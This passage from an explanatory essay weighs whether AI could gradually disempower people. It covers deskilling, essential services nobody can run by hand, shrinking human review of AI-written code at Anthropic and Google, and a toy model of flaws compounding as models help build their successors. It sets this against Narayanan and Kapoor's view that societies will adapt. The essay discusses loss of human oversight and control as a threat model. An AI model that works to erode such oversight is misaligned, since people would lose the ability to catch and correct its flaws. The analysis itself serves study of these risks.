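6. If many institutions drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Competition alone can drive each of these steps, even if no AI seeks power, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon take over. Never-skilling could therefore begin before the AI is good enough to do the work.

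The closest historical parallel is states that live on oil money instead of taxes. These states tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and has remained one. Pensioners also have a lot of political influence in many countries, although nobody depends on their labour. These examples suggest that institutions can keep serving people they don't need, though they come from societies that still needed most other people.

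If this process has begun, it is at an early stage. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US economic output has stayed around 60% for over a century.

### When the loss would be permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lose any realistic way of getting it back. Dependence alone doesn't meet these conditions. A modern city depends completely on electricity, but voters can still replace the politicians who regulate the power supply.

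Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that several things would have to go wrong for the loss to be permanent. Workers could no longer win concessions by striking, because AI would do their jobs. Governments could ignore protests, because AI would have replaced the police and soldiers who might refuse orders. Laws and markets might become too complicated for people to see what had gone wrong. A country that took power back from AI could also fall behind its rivals.

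Using one institution to make up for the failure of another might not work either. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but they would rely on the state for it, and the state would no longer need them.

Deskilling makes recovery harder, because a legal right to overrule a machine helps little if people can't tell when to use it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a process in which officials come to see human deliberation as inefficient and delegate more, people's abilities decline, and eventually nobody can contest the system's decisions. This is plausible, but the process can be interrupted at any step. Amazon, for example, added human approval for AI-assisted changes after its outages.

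Nobody knows where the point of no return would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had given up their authority. It also says the idea still needs a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone.

### Essential services that nobody can run by hand

A narrower route to catastrophe combines lost skills with a common-cause failure. Kulveit and colleagues cite a hypothesis by Atoosa Kasirzadeh that AI could gradually wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Suppose a country's power grid, hospitals and payment systems all rely on the same AI, and a fault disables it for weeks. The disruption would be serious but temporary if enough people could still run these services by hand, but if those people had retired years ago, shortages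 of power and medicine could kill many people.

Recovery time depends on how many experts are left. Suppose it takes 1,600 trained operators to run the grid by hand, and each operator can train one more every three months. A country that still has 800 operators needs three months to train enough. A country with 50 needs 15 months, and one with none has to relearn the job from manuals. Recovery could also stall if the AI's data centres need power from the grid while the grid's operators need the AI.

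This risk is hypothetical so far. The simultaneous AI outages of September 2026 ended within hours, and no country seems to have been unable to restore an essential service because it had lost the people who could run it. Even a long outage would normally end, so it is more likely to cause a deadly disaster than a permanent loss of control. The risk is also fairly easy to guard against, since a utility can keep some staff in practice and rehearse working without the AI.

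### Less human checking inside AI companies

AI companies already use AI to write much of their own code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. Google said in April that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approve it (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*).

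People struggle to read code as fast as it is now produced. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company calls human review a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) says customers have the same problem and skim many changes instead of reading them closely.

The team that makes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, says in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) that it now aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes engineers have to undo. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), AI agents look for bugs in every change and vote on what they find, another AI review looks for security flaws, and a classifier decides how many people, if any, must approve the change.

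Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If the changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the total number of reverts would still have risen by a fifth. The total also excludes any faults that nobody noticed.

paddo objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own records, a second model reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. Those changes may not be typical, and another review by Claude might have found some of the same bugs.

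InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of the code. The same is probably true of many large programs that people wrote, but each part of those programs usually had an author who understood it.

Data from other software companies show that human review is under strain but hasn't disappeared. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani) cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams used AI more, the number of changes merged with no review rose by 31.3%. These findings can both be true if reviewers spend longer on the changes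 they read but let more through unread.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. An AI code review company sponsored the survey.

A flaw in one AI model could pass into the next, because AI companies increasingly use their models to write the code and run the experiments for new ones. This is a larger worry than an ordinary bug in a coding tool, which won't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic warns that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could "compound as the models build their successors" until people lose control of them. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI has also described self-improving AI as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information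 about it.

A simple model shows how the amount of checking could matter. Suppose each flaw in a model would lead to 1.5 flaws in its successor if nobody checked, and that checks remove a share c of them. The number of flaws is then multiplied in each generation by

1.5 × (1 − c)

If checks remove half of the flaws in each generation, 100 flaws fall to about 18 after six generations. If checks remove only a fifth, the same 100 grow to about 300. The number of flaws grows whenever checks remove less than a third of them, so a moderate decline in checking could be enough to start that growth. Nobody has measured these numbers for real models, and flaws may not multiply in this way.

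AI reviewers could also increase c. When Anthropic looked back at incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that an automatic Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. People still choose the goals and judge the results of AI research at Anthropic, and the company says models can't yet build their successors alone.

### The case that societies will adapt

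The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be time to correct mistakes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because firms first have to build useful products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They compare AI to electricity, which took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics because factories had to change their whole layout to benefit from it.

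They expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because AI often does worse in practice than in tests. A tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when its maker, the software company Epic, tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Visible accidents also lead to corrections. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed, and regulators responded with measures such as circuit breakers that halt trading. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the cost of that neglect. Safety has also helped driverless car companies succeed. Cruise took more risks than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind.

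Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the pessimists that having a person approve every AI action tends to fail. Either the person starts approving actions without properly checking them, or the firm loses out to a less careful competitor. But they think other controls can work, including regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person only when something looks wrong, and strict limits on what an AI can access. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of controlling AI, partly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable.

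They recognise some exceptions. Their analysis leaves out military AI, and they accept that neither markets nor regulators dealt well with social media, where it is hard to prove what caused a harm. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they admit that the US government has invested too little in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

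Critics dispute the slow timetable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits apply to its progress. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a change can start gradually and still be unlike earlier ones.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that generative AI assisted with 0.5% to 3.5% of US work hours in 2024. The 2026 figure is 5.3%, so most work is still done without it. Anthropic's code, however, went from mostly human-written to mostly AI-written in little more than a year. But Anthropic makes the tool and employs some of the people best able to use it, so a hospital would probably take longer to make a similar change.

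In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even AI that improves itself would face external limits, such as laws and the time organisations need to change, so rapid improvement alone would not make them abandon their view. Their argument is more convincing for hospitals than for AI companies, which can use a new model to work on its successor without waiting for the rest of the economy.

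### Whether partial automation will last long enough to matter

Another objection is that AI will take over whole jobs before people lose many skills. Anthropic reports that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, and that AI could complete tasks that take a person weeks in 2027. In Caosun and Aral's example of a worker who loses skill by using AI, output took about seven years to fall below its original level. If AI can do the whole job safely within three years, the lost skill may not matter.

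However, the measure behind this trend counts a task as within reach if AI succeeds half the time. Reading mammograms without a human check would require far higher reliability. Progress could also stall when AI can replace most trainees but still needs experts to catch its mistakes, and partial automation could then last for decades.

Even if partial automation is short-lived, the habits and staffing levels that employers settle on now may outlast it. A company that gets used to merging code without reading it will probably do the same with the next model's code. A hospital that stops training radiologists for five years will be short of experienced ones long after it starts again. The shortage could get worse if people believe partial automation will soon end and are discouraged from entering a profession that still needs them.

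A short phase of partial automation is even less reassuring inside AI companies. If flaws can pass from one model to the next, the best chance to catch them would be in the few years when people still check part of the work.

### Where the two sides disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor's best examples involve losses that everyone could see, such as a market crash or a car accident. Kulveit and colleagues worry about losses that people could miss because the economy is growing and public services are efficient. Skill loss can also be hard to see while the AI works. The optimists' case is therefore weaker for slow declines unless someone measures them directly.

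The sides also disagree about how much time there will be to rebuild lost skills. If adoption takes decades, a profession can notice a shortage of experts and train more while some are still working. But if most firms in an industry automate within a few years, they may all discover the shortage at once and compete for the same few teachers.

The disagreement about competition may be the hardest to settle. Anthropic says it would slow or pause developing its most advanced AI if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would achieve much less. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that even those who see the danger feel unable to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that regulation has ended many such races, and that countries have their own reasons to regulate because accidents mostly harm the country where they happen. They note that countries raced to build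 nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Their reply is more convincing for an unsafe hospital system than for a flawed AI model used around the world.

Both sides have suggested what to measure. Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and whether democratic processes still change what governments do. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the speed of adoption a key measure and are planning an early-warning system to show when AI agents become capable enough to transform a field. Rapid adoption in high-stakes work before regulators could respond would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view, while widespread adoption in which people kept successfully overruling AI would count against that of Kulveit and colleagues.

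Both sides could probably also accept a test of whether people can take work back from AI. A hospital or power company would run a service without AI for a week each year, with the AI on standby, and record how much work its staff completed and how many mistakes they made. AI companies could plant flaws in the code and data for a small experimental model, then report how many their staff and AI reviewers caught before training began. The pessimists' case would be much stronger if organisations did worse every year and still handed over more work, and much weaker if they found the decline and reversed it without losing out to competitors.
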